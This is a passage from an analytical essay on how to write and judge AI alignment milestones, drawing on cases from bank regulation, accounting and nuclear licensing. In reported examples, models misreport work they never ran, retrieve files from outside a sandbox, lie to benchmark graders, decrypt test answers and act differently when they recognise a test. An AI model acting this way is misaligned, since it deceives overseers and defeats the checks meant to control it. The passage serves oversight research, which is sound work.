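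Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, doubts that the test models resemble the misaligned systems that concern him most. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so simply probing their behaviour works well, but it may stop working on more capable models. Marks also wants tests that use faults that arose by accident, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o, though nobody has a complete answer key for those cases.

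### Reading a model's internals

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. If this worked reliably, it could expose a model that behaved well only because it predicted that it was being watched.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity at one point in a text into an English description. In one session, an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code. The autoencoder's descriptions at that point included the words "never actually ran it in the session".

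The transcript confirmed that reading, but often there is nothing to check a reading against. In another session, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating a conversation with a distressed user as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. Anthropic also applied the method to transcripts its monitoring had already flagged, so the results can't be used to estimate how often such readings are right or how much they miss.

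A test can be fixed in advance when someone has planted the behavior that auditors must find, because their answers can then be checked. In the agent experiments that Marks describes, interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data improved the agent's success most. Marks thought this might be the best evidence yet that interpretability was becoming useful for alignment. But in AuditBench, the most helpful tool did not look inside the model. A rule could require an interpretability tool to raise auditors' success by a stated amount. A requirement that "internal readings show no harmful goals" would be a standard, because someone would have to decide how far to trust the readings.

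### Formal guarantees

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. A computer can check the proof, so a rule requiring it to pass that check would need almost no judgement to apply. AI has made such proofs much easier to write. Fable 5.2 put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours, according to Anthropic.

The difficult part for alignment is the specification. Carlsmith's account of loss of control depends on what users and designers intended, and nobody has expressed those intentions in a mathematical form that would support a proof about a frontier model. Proofs are more promising for the software around a model, such as the sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the model from reaching other files.

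Even a proof covers only what its author thought to include. One of Anthropic's outside testers placed Fable 5.1 in a sandbox but let it send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model submitted code that retrieved files from outside the sandbox. A correct proof about the sandbox might not have prevented this if it left out the compiler.

Sandboxes are part of AI control, which aims to stop a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. UK AISI wants researchers to test control measures by having one team direct a model to attempt sabotage while another team tries to catch it. Marks thinks control is much easier to measure with a score than alignment is. A funder or regulator might reasonably prefer a control milestone for that reason, as long as nobody later treats meeting it as evidence that the model is aligned.

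Developers currently reach their overall conclusions by combining several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its claim that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of the current models' training, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic labels these supporting claims with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely". An adjudicator can weigh such claims, but a rule based on them would have to include a way to turn them into a result.

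Numbers don't remove the need for judgement unless someone also sets a pass mark. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic's newer system card leaves it unclear what higher number would have triggered the next threshold, even for biological capability, where there are plenty of scores. Mowshowitz still thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

### Whether anyone else can repeat the measurement

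An adjudicator can't apply a rule without access to the facts, and developers often withhold the material that outsiders would need to check a safety claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, should require better evidence for the safety claims it publishes. It describes an "evidential inversion" in which the most consequential claims in frontier safety are often the hardest to reproduce, whereas researchers in most of machine learning are expected to disclose more when a claim matters more. It cites a 2025 transparency index on which developers averaged 40 out of 100, and none adequately disclosed how much its test material overlapped with its training data.

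Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims, such as "the model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in this set", from normative ones, such as "the model is safe enough to release". This is close to the distinction between rules and standards. An outsider would need the prompts, the instructions for judging answers, the scoring method and the exact version of the model to repeat the refusal measurement, and a rule about refusals would have to specify the same things.

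Under their proposal, authors would normally publish everything needed to rerun a test. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the material instead. If confidential review was also impossible, authors could still report the result, but they could not use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or fit for release.

The proposal would apply only to papers submitted to the conference, but developers make many of their most important claims in system cards. Outsiders do study these cards. For example, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess the reporting, but it did not evaluate the models.

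A reproducible test can still be a poor proxy, since a second laboratory could repeat a misleading test perfectly. If a developer can read the test beforehand, it can train on the answers, so for a milestone, giving an independent tester confidential access may work better than publishing the test in full.

For someone drafting a rule in late 2026, the measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Could a rule rest on it today? | Why |
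|---|---|---|
| Rate of one defined behaviour on a fixed test | Yes, for that behaviour on that test | The result is easy to count, but related tests of the same model gave anything from 0.06% to 100% |
| Overall score in an automated audit | Only to compare models on the same version | Absolute scores depend on the scenarios, and internal evaluations missed serious incidents |
| Honesty under pressure | Yes, for that kind of lying | MASK separates honesty from knowledge, but it covers a small part of alignment |
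| Success in finding planted objectives | Yes, for a grant to improve auditing; not as proof that a model is aligned | The right answer is known, but success may not carry over to objectives that arise by accident |
| Readings of a model's internals | Only through their effect on audits with a known answer | There is usually no independent way to check a reading |
| Success in stopping deliberate sabotage | Yes, for a control milestone | It measures the safeguards, and a misaligned model could pass |
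| Formal proof | Yes, for some software around a model; no, for the model's alignment | A computer can check the proof, but nobody has a suitable specification of alignment |

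## How can each form be gamed?

A measure can track alignment well until money or permission depends on it, which gives the people being judged a reason to game the milestone. A team may do this without lying, by practising on exactly the kind of model that the test uses or leaving failed runs out of its report, and may think of this as ordinary preparation.

### Goodhart's law

Discussing monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the observation and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

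Manheim and Garrabrant later identified four mechanisms behind the law. The mildest is regressional. The measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting the highest scorers also selects for luck and other irrelevant qualities. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In the extremal case, pressure to score well pushes scores outside the range where the correlation held. For example, scores of 10 to 15 out of 20 might reflect how well auditors understand models, while a score of 20 might mostly reflect tuning to the test.

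The causal mechanism operates when raising the measure does not advance the goal. In a hypothetical example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A system trained to score answers may then learn to reward length, and selecting for its scores produces longer answers that are no better. Finally, in the adversarial case, someone manipulates the measure on purpose. The paper says its results are not expected to capture this, because the models in its experiments were too weak to attempt it, but warns that later models might be able to.

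How much damage this does depends on how far the measure can depart from the goal. Write the measure M as

M = G + D

where G is the true goal and D is the discrepancy between them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result depends on the tail of D, meaning how common very large discrepancies are. If they are extremely rare, a very high score is still good evidence of real progress. If they are fairly common, the highest scores may come mainly from cases where D is huge. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful.

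A leaked answer key could take a team from 10 correct answers to 20 without any improvement in its methods, which would produce a very large D. A prize for the highest score would tend to go to whoever had the key. A pass mark is somewhat safer because teams gain nothing by scoring above it, but a team with the key would still pass.

Goodhart's law is a bigger problem for rules than for standards, because a rule commits the adjudicator to a measure even after people have learned to exploit it. A panel applying a standard can stop trusting a bad measure, but it loses this advantage if it always defers to the same benchmark.

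### Work that the measure leaves out

A measure can also distort research without anyone exploiting a flaw in the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has good measures of output and its staff respond strongly to bonuses. Staff usually have several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. A bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. For example, paying teachers by their pupils' test results may lead them to neglect the pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

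A team working towards the milestone on hidden objectives could learn to recognise the traces that a particular training method leaves in a model, or it could study how unwanted objectives arise by accident. Only the first is sure to raise its score out of 20, and it could raise it a lot, given how much the training method mattered in AuditBench. A larger payment for passing gives the team a stronger reason to drop the study of accidental objectives. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests paying researchers mostly a fixed sum and tying little or no pay to the test.

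A panel can give credit for both kinds of work, which is an advantage of a standard. But panels find some work easier to appreciate. If a striking demonstration impresses the panel more than a careful negative result, teams will produce demonstrations.

### Loopholes

People have long avoided tax by satisfying the words of a rule while defeating its purpose. In 1928 an American, Evelyn Gregory, wanted to take valuable shares out of a company she owned without paying the tax on a dividend. She created a second company, moved the shares into it, dissolved it within days and received the shares herself. These steps fitted the wording of the statute's definition of a corporate reorganisation, but the Supreme Court ruled against her in 1935 because the reorganisation had no business purpose. The decision closed the loophole by adding something like a standard to the rule, which meant that taxpayers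 could no longer rely on the text alone to know what the law allowed.

A rule with a numerical threshold can be gamed by staying just below it. For many years, US accounting rules treated a lease much like a purchase if it covered at least 75% of the asset's useful life, so the company had to record a debt on its balance sheet. A company could avoid this by signing a lease for 74%. Limits on the computing power used to train AI models create a similar temptation.

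The short version of "18 of 20" doesn't prevent auditors from practising on models that the same people prepared in the same way, or from getting help from someone who knows the answers. A drafter can close each loophole that comes to mind, but each fix makes the rule longer. Loopholes are mainly a problem for rules, because the adjudicator of a standard can refuse to count a result that misses the point.

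### Luck and repeated attempts

Some teams will pass a fixed test by luck. If auditors classify each model correctly with probability p, and their verdicts are independent, their chance of getting at least 18 of 20 right is

P = Σ C(20, k) p^k (1 − p)^(20 − k), summed over k = 18, 19 and 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k verdicts are right. For a team that is right 80% of the time, this gives a 13.7% chance of exactly 18, 5.8% of 19 and 1.2% of 20, or about 21% in total. If the team may try m times on fresh sets of models, its chance of passing at least once is

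1 − (1 − P)^m

With three attempts, the 80% team passes half the time. The table compares this with pooling the verdicts from all three attempts and requiring 54 of 60, the same 90% pass mark.

| True accuracy | One attempt | Best of 3 | Best of 10 | At least 54 of 60, all attempts counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (tossing a coin) | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.2% | Practically 0 |
| 80% | 21% | 50% | 90% | 3% |
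| 90% | 68% | 97% | Over 99.9% | 61% |

Retries make a pass less informative. Suppose half of all teams give correct verdicts 80% of the time and the other half 90%. A team that passes on a single attempt has a 77% chance of being in the better half. If every team gets three attempts and needs only one pass, that chance falls to 66%. If the result instead depends on all 60 verdicts from the three attempts, it rises to 95%.

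A limit of one attempt is simple, but it fails about a third of the teams with 90% accuracy. Counting all 60 verdicts fails slightly more of those teams but passes far fewer of the teams with 80% accuracy. It also requires preparing and auditing 40 more models. A drafter who thinks 80% accuracy is good enough should lower the pass mark openly instead of letting retries lower it.

Auditing by AI agents needs a limit on attempts, because agents can easily repeat them. Someone guessing at random would have a 63% chance of passing at least once in 5,000 attempts. The limit also has to apply to collaborators as a group, or a laboratory could enter the same method under ten team names.

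The arithmetic assumes that verdicts are independent and the models are new each time. If the organisers reuse models and tell teams their results, the teams can learn the answers, and retries will help them more than the table shows. If Fabien Roger is right that a method nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on a given model, retries on similar models will help less than it shows.

### Selective evidence and persuasion

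Retries are also a problem for standards, where they are harder to see. The 80% team could run ten audits privately and show a panel only the best one, which would have a 90% chance of showing at least 18 correct answers. The panel could allow for the other nine runs only if it knew about them. Selective evidence therefore harms standards more than rules, if the rule specifies who runs the test and counts every attempt. A panel can reduce the difference by making teams register each experiment before they run it.

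Applicants can also persuade a judge with a convincing account of the work, and some of those accounts may come from the system being judged. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes running a cheating benchmark on Claude Fable 5.2. Automated graders marked some of the model's attempts as cheating. After skimming them, peralice suspected that the graders had bugs, because the model's explanations made its solutions seem legitimate. When peralice looked more closely, they found that the model had lied about its solutions, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code. A panel that reads a long safety case in a few days, with a model's help, could make the same mistake and have no reason to look again.

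Capture is a slower way to game a standard. An adjudicator may come to favour the organisations it judges because it depends on them for information, shares their outlook, or hopes to work for them. Companies can also capture the drafting of a rule, but only before the text is settled, and outsiders can then read the result. A captured panel can favour one applicant at a time and describe each favour as a judgement about the evidence. The conflict of interest is clearest when a developer judges itself, since it has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

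Even an honest panel may be lenient towards a large developer if refusing approval would mean writing off an expensive training run. The regulator facing a single large bank in Kotowski and colleagues' model is in a similar position.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

Bank regulation provides unusually good evidence of what happens when a requirement on a company depends on the company's own judgement. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied a 2007 German reform. Under the older approach, an ordinary corporate loan without collateral had a fixed risk weight, however risky the borrower. The new approach let a bank use its own statistical models to estimate, among other things, the probability that a borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

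This was a mixed form. The formula for turning estimates into capital was a rule, but the bank's estimates relied heavily on judgement, as did the supervisor's decision to approve each model. Supervision was serious on paper, since banks had to show that they had used a model internally for at least three years and had to validate it annually after approval.

Banks moved their loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time, so a single firm could have loans from two banks in the same year, one under each approach. Both banks estimated the firm's chance of default, but only one could lower its required capital by making the estimate low. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than the others. For a typical borrower, that reduced the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

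Honest mistakes seem unlikely to explain the difference. Loans under the new approach carried higher interest rates overall, which suggests the banks knew the loans were risky. Underestimation was worse at banks that were short of capital, and for safer borrowers, where a small change in the estimate saved the most capital. It was also worse under the version of the reform that let banks estimate more of the inputs. Behn and colleagues roughly estimate that using actual default rates would have raised required capital for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

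Banks didn't appear to revise their estimates for existing loans when the approach changed, but the errors were larger for loans issued after the reform. Behn and colleagues do not allege outright fraud. They compare this pattern to Goodhart's law, because the models became less accurate once capital depended on them.

Large banks gained the most. The new approach was expensive to set up, and only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted it, but those 45 made about half the loans. After adopting it, they increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the old approach. An alignment milestone that required each developer to build its own elaborate safety case might similarly favour the few companies that could afford one.

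Banks underreported risk less for the very few borrowers that also had a credit rating from an outside agency. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks were more cautious there because the supervisor could compare their estimates with the outside rating. Drafters might similarly discourage a developer from exaggerating its progress by requiring independent measurement of even a small sample. Behn and colleagues also conclude that simpler rules with less discretion could work better when misconduct is hard to detect.

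### Finance chiefs under precise and imprecise requirements

Experiments in accounting suggest the opposite. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two in which chief financial officers decided how to report a company's finances under either a more precise or a less precise requirement. Accountants call both kinds of requirement "standards", though the more precise one worked more like a legal rule. The officers were less likely to report aggressively under the less precise wording. They also agreed with each other more, although one might expect vague wording to produce more disagreement.

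A strong audit committee, the part of a company's board that oversees its reporting, made aggressive reporting less likely under the precise wording but made no difference under the imprecise wording. This suggests strong oversight matters more for a fixed threshold than for a general requirement, at least for this kind of decision.

Kang and Lin (2011), in *Effects of the type of accounting standards*, similarly found that, among 96 accounting students, those with a motive to report aggressively did so more under rules. *Standard precision and aggressive financial reporting* notes that earlier evidence does not support the expectation that bright lines reduce manipulation by leaving less to judgement. Managers tend to arrange transactions to fit the rule. But when preparers stand to gain from long-term rather than short-term results, precise wording has been associated with lower reported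 income in the current year.

A finance chief who stretches a general requirement has to defend the choice to people who can see the transaction, and cannot use a threshold as an excuse. The banks' supervisors, by contrast, could not easily tell whether an estimate was too low, because defaults are uncertain and a large bank might have over 100 models. A standard may therefore resist gaming well when the adjudicator can see the relevant facts and poorly when the applicant controls them. Much of the evidence about frontier models resembles the banks' case, because the developer holds the model, the training records and most of the test results. A research team that publishes its models and code is closer to the finance chief's position.

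These studies, however, are of accountants and bankers, and none compared a pure rule with a pure standard for a research goal. The finance chiefs' decisions were also hypothetical.

### Hiding the weights

A drafter can discourage gaming by keeping part of the test secret. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an employer who wants work done on two tasks, when only the employee knows which is easier. If the employer announces how much each task will count, the employee concentrates on the easier one. If the employer hides the weights, an employee who dislikes risk will divide effort more evenly.

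Suppose a team has ten months to spend on two tasks. The funder will pay £3,000 per month of work on one task and £1,000 per month on the other, without saying which is which. If the team spends all ten months on one task, it receives either £30,000 or £10,000. If it splits the time equally, it is certain to receive £20,000. The average is £20,000 either way, so a team that dislikes risk has a reason to split its time.

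Hiding the weights works only under certain conditions. A team indifferent to risk would still choose the easier task, and so would a cautious team if that task were easier by a wide enough margin. The funder must also need work on both tasks, or an even split has no value. Ederer and colleagues find that secrecy imposes more risk on the employee, so good teams might refuse the grant or ask for more money. Ederer and colleagues also identify some settings where hiding the weights is still better than announcing them, and even eliminates the loss caused by the employee's private knowledge.

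A small research group that depends on one grant is more likely than a large AI company to meet the condition about risk. The group would also find it hardest to bear.

The organisers of the hidden-objectives test could keep secret how many of the 20 models have a hidden objective and how they planted each one. That would prevent a team from passing by labelling every model suspect and discourage teams from specialising in a single planting method. The test would still be a rule, because the organisers would settle its content before the work began. But teams would know less about what they had to achieve.

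Under a standard, applicants don't know exactly how much each factor will count, and nobody has to keep the weights secret. This uncertainty fades if the same panel serves for years, and experienced applicants will learn the panel's preferences sooner than newcomers.

### Tests that wear out

It is hard to keep a popular test secret. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, was for a time among the main measures of AI coding ability. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A milestone tied to the benchmark could therefore have been met by a model that lacked the skill, or missed by one that had it.

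Models can also find the answers during a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) discusses BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web. Answers to such benchmarks leak into academic papers, blog posts and public code discussions, where a model may find them while searching. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 went further by recognising which benchmark it was taking and decrypting the answers. This is close to the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, with the tested system manipulating the measure.

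Public tests become less informative over time under both forms, but the problem is worse under rules. A panel applying a standard can ignore a score that it knows to be worthless, while under a rule the score still counts until somebody changes the text.

### Models that recognise the test

AI models can often distinguish a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model might behave well only in situations it identifies as tests. It might also behave worse in tests if it treats actions in a simulation as having no consequences.

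Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 records from tests mixed with 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did better than its predecessors.

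Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their figures measure what models can recognise when prompted, not how often models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. The scores also depended partly on which company's model had written the real-use records, and this effect was large enough to change the ranking of the models.

Developers' reports suggest that models are increasingly aware of being tested. In October 2025 Anthropic chose not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had shown many clear signs of recognising them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). In 2026 Anthropic reported that mentions of being tested were significantly more common in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

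The latest figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit sessions, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card barely estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an adjudicator can't tell whether to adjust a score up or down.

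Models may behave better or worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar real situations, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate.

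The experiment by peralice had a different result. In one environment that tempted models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice began the instructions with a sentence identifying the environment as a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The two studies may be compatible, because the sentence hinted at the test's purpose as well as revealing that it was a test. But the experiment covered only one environment and took a few days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

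These effects could cause a rule with a fixed pass mark to pass a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, or to fail a trustworthy model that misunderstands the test's purpose. A panel can discount a suspicious result, as Anthropic did with Haiku 4.5, but it can't recover the missing information. If all the panel's evidence comes from tests that the model recognises, a standard will be little better protected than a rule.

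In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes removing details of specific tests from the training data of potentially dangerous models. This is like hiding the weights from a research team, except that the details are hidden from the model. Cam's reasons are mostly conceptual so far, and experiments are under way.

A requirement that a model rarely mention being tested would be easy to check, but it would be a poor measure, because models can recognise a test without saying so. A developer could meet it by training its model to stop mentioning tests. Comparing test results with conduct in real use, which OpenAI is starting to track, would be harder to game. But this comparison isn't possible for a milestone that governs a model's first release, because nobody outside the company has used the model yet.

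## Who decides whether a milestone has been met, and at what cost?

A milestone has no effect until somebody declares that a team or developer has met it. Whoever decides needs evidence, enough access to check it, a way to reach a finding, and a procedure for handling disagreements. The table shows what each of these involves for both versions of the hidden-objectives milestone.

| Step | "At least 18 of 20" | "Reliably detect", in a panel's judgement |
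|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The auditors' answers and the key | Anything that bears on reliability, including failed audits |
| Access | Enough to check that the organisers ran the test as written | Enough to find what the applicant left out |
| Finding | A count | A judgement, with reasons |
| Dispute | Whether the test went properly, and what an unclear term means | The same, and whether the panel weighed the evidence sensibly |
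| Appeal | Count again, or run the test again | Ask other experts, or check that the panel was fair |

A clerk could often apply the rule. But suppose the organisers' training failed to plant the intended objective in one of the 20 models. The auditors call that model clean, their answer doesn't match the answer key, and they finish on 17. Somebody then has to investigate what happened in training to decide whether they deserve the eighteenth point.

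An appeal against a count can end in agreement because anyone can repeat the count, but an appeal against a panel's judgement replaces one group of experts with another whose judgement may be no better. Appeal bodies therefore often check only that the panel followed a fair procedure and gave reasons.

### Tests written into a reactor's licence

US nuclear licensing is one of the most thorough attempts to specify in advance the criteria a complicated machine must meet before anyone may use it. Under the older process, a company got a construction permit based on a preliminary design and applied for an operating licence later, so a finished plant could stand idle while the regulator deliberated. A newer process lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grant a single licence for construction and operation. That licence lists inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC).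 By law the list must be necessary and sufficient to give "reasonable assurance" that the company has built the plant, and will run it, as the licence and safety law require. "Reasonable assurance" is a standard, and the list turns it into rules before the company builds the reactor.

NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024) explains how this works in practice. The company performs every test and sends a notice for each item it completes. NRC staff review all the notices but inspect only a sample of the work. Once the company has reported the whole list complete, the NRC decides whether it has met every criterion. The company cannot load fuel until the NRC decides that it has.

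Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were the first to go through the whole process. The NRC licensed them in February 2012. Southern Nuclear, the operator, reported Unit 3's list complete on 29 July 2022, and the NRC authorised operation five days later. For Unit 4, the same step took eight days in July 2023. A regulator that had left the question open until the plant was finished would have faced the problem Kotowski and colleagues describe, in which an expensive investment makes it very hard to refuse.

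The quick finish depended on a lot of earlier work. Southern and the NRC cut the number of ITAAC in Unit 3's licence from 875 to 398 by deleting some and merging others, which required amending the licence. The NRC completed 195 amendment requests for the two units, not all of them about ITAAC. In *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, Roberts, who managed the ITAAC for Southern, puts the average wait for an amendment at 223 days. Merging also meant that Southern could not close a combined item until it had finished every part, even if it had done some of the work years earlier.

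By September 2023, NRC staff had billed Southern for about 320,000 hours of licensing and oversight. They had probably spent another 1,080,000 hours on work they did not bill to the project, though NRC is less confident that all of those hours belong to Vogtle. At 1,800 hours a year, the total is nearly 800 person-years, not counting anyone at Southern. Direct inspection (watching work or reading test documents) took about 49,000 hours, or 15% of the billed time. The rest included travel, preparation, writing reports, licensing and adjusting to repeated construction delays. A funder who budgets only for the hours that judges spend looking at evidence could badly underestimate the cost.

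In the cost formula for rules and standards, drafting a rule is worth the cost only if the rule is then used in enough decisions. Most of Vogtle's list came from the certified design of its reactor, so that other plants could share it. The NRC had hired staff because it expected a "nuclear renaissance" of 22 new reactors. A South Carolina company began two more reactors of the same design but abandoned them in 2017, which left Vogtle's two as the only reactors under construction in the country.

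### Arguments the list did not prevent

Some of the disputes at Vogtle arose because a criterion was more exact than safety required. One item required a coating inside the containment building to have a density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot. When a batch measured 99.88, Southern had to write an analysis justifying its use, and the NRC had to review it. Another item specified nitrogen as the pressurising gas for a flow test. Compressed air would have been technically acceptable and let Southern do the test sooner, but using it required a licence amendment and an exemption. A third item required an "as-built" inspection of cable sheaths before fuel loading, and the NRC agreed to change it because workers could install the parts only after the fuel was in.

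Other disputes were about what the requirements meant. For the barriers that control access by people and vehicles, Southern thought it had to show only that they were arranged correctly, while the NRC thought Southern also had to show that they worked. Southern eventually ran the extra tests. Several items required tests under "pre-operational" pressure, temperature and flow, which neither the licence nor the safety analysis defined. For one set of valves, testing at full operating conditions would have significantly strained the plant. An alignment test that required "realistic deployment conditions" could be disputed in the same way.

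The NRC also found that it needed some discretion. Certain items required pipes and components to meet an entire engineering code, so a few specks of metal left by welding counted as a failure to conform. The staff created a category of "minor" findings so they could respond to such problems in proportion to the danger. They had to judge what was minor, which made the system of rules slightly more like a standard.

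When a nuclear plant does not match its licence, it may be easier to change the licence than the plant. In 2020, according to the NRC's licensing board, Southern asked to alter the minimum earthquake gap between two buildings because part of one wall, as built, did not conform. Such a request can have good engineering reasons. But if an adjudicator may amend a test after seeing the result, a failure can become a pass, so a milestone written as a rule should also state who may change it and when.

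Outsiders had little room to object. A local group, Nuclear Watch South, complained in 2020 that Southern's notices about Unit 3's concrete walls and shield building lacked detail. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2020) refused it a hearing. The group had to present evidence that Southern had failed, or would fail, to meet a particular criterion, and that specific consequences for safety would follow. It also had to ask Southern for any missing information before complaining to the NRC, but it had not. It could not use the hearing to argue that a test was too weak, because the NRC had settled that when it granted the licence. Other kinds of petition remained open for that argument. Blanton notes in *ITAAC Hearing Process Lessons Learned* that this was the only such petition at Vogtle, so nobody has yet tested the procedure for a full hearing.

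Limited access to the evidence made the group's task harder. A company does not have to file its test reports with the NRC. It sends enough information to support its conclusion and keeps the reports at the site, where NRC inspectors can read them. Someone who doubted that an AI developer had passed a fixed alignment test might likewise know the criterion but be unable to see the evidence. Anyone who thought "18 of 20" was too easy would have to object before the drafter finished writing it.

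The NRC concluded that the process had protected the public and caused no unnecessary delay, although it was assessing its own work. For future lists, it recommends defining terms clearly, allowing a range around numerical limits where appropriate, and walking through the tests with the company beforehand. A funder could copy the walk-through cheaply by running a milestone's test once on a practice case before any grant begins.

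### Safety cases

The closest precedent for a milestone written as a standard is the safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases in the nuclear industry in 1965. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator argues that a specific system meets it in a specific setting. British offshore oil operators, for example, cannot run a platform until the regulator has accepted their safety case.

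The reviewer of one has to judge whether the operator has identified the hazards, whether the evidence supports each claim, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is very different from working down a list of tests. In the hidden-objectives example, the claim would be that auditors can detect hidden objectives in frontier models, and a score of 18 out of 20 would be evidence for it. An argument has to connect the two, for example by explaining why the planted objectives resemble ones that arise by accident. Assessing that argument is the hardest part of the review. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published framework for AI because it omits the argument and rests the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on evidence.

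Feakins and colleagues' main objection to safety cases for AI is about timing. In aerospace or nuclear power, engineers start the case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written about a case that a developer assembles after training to justify release. Feakins and colleagues think this amounts to arguing that a model is safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Engineers do test aircraft engines, including for bird strikes, but the engines' safety also rests on years of design decisions meant to reduce risk. An equivalent case for AI would explain, for instance, what the developer changed in training to make deception less likely.

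Without that history, a safety case can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone had already decided. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people aboard. An independent review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. A panel reviewing an AI model with a long record of good behaviour could easily make the same assumption.

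Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Both could be right, since Greenblatt's complaint applies most strongly to a document a developer writes at the end to defend a decision it wants to make. A reviewer could ask to see earlier drafts and check whether the argument ever led the developer to change anything.

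In an influential AI paper, Clymer and colleagues proposed turning successful safety-case arguments into fixed requirements, as precedent can turn a standard into a rule. Feakins and colleagues oppose this because they value safety cases for being flexible and specific to their context. But if every case stays unique, reviewers start nearly from scratch each time, and applying the standard never takes less work. The cases can also be long, since some analyse individual components as well as the whole system.

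Reviewers in older industries can also draw on settled engineering knowledge. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no such stable scientific consensus for frontier AI. Two competent panels might therefore disagree about the same safety case without either having made an obvious mistake.

### Who pays the auditor

Even a simple numerical limit depends on someone reporting the number honestly. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit by a private firm. The pollution limits are rules, and the safeguards on auditors looked strict. Auditors needed a certificate, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

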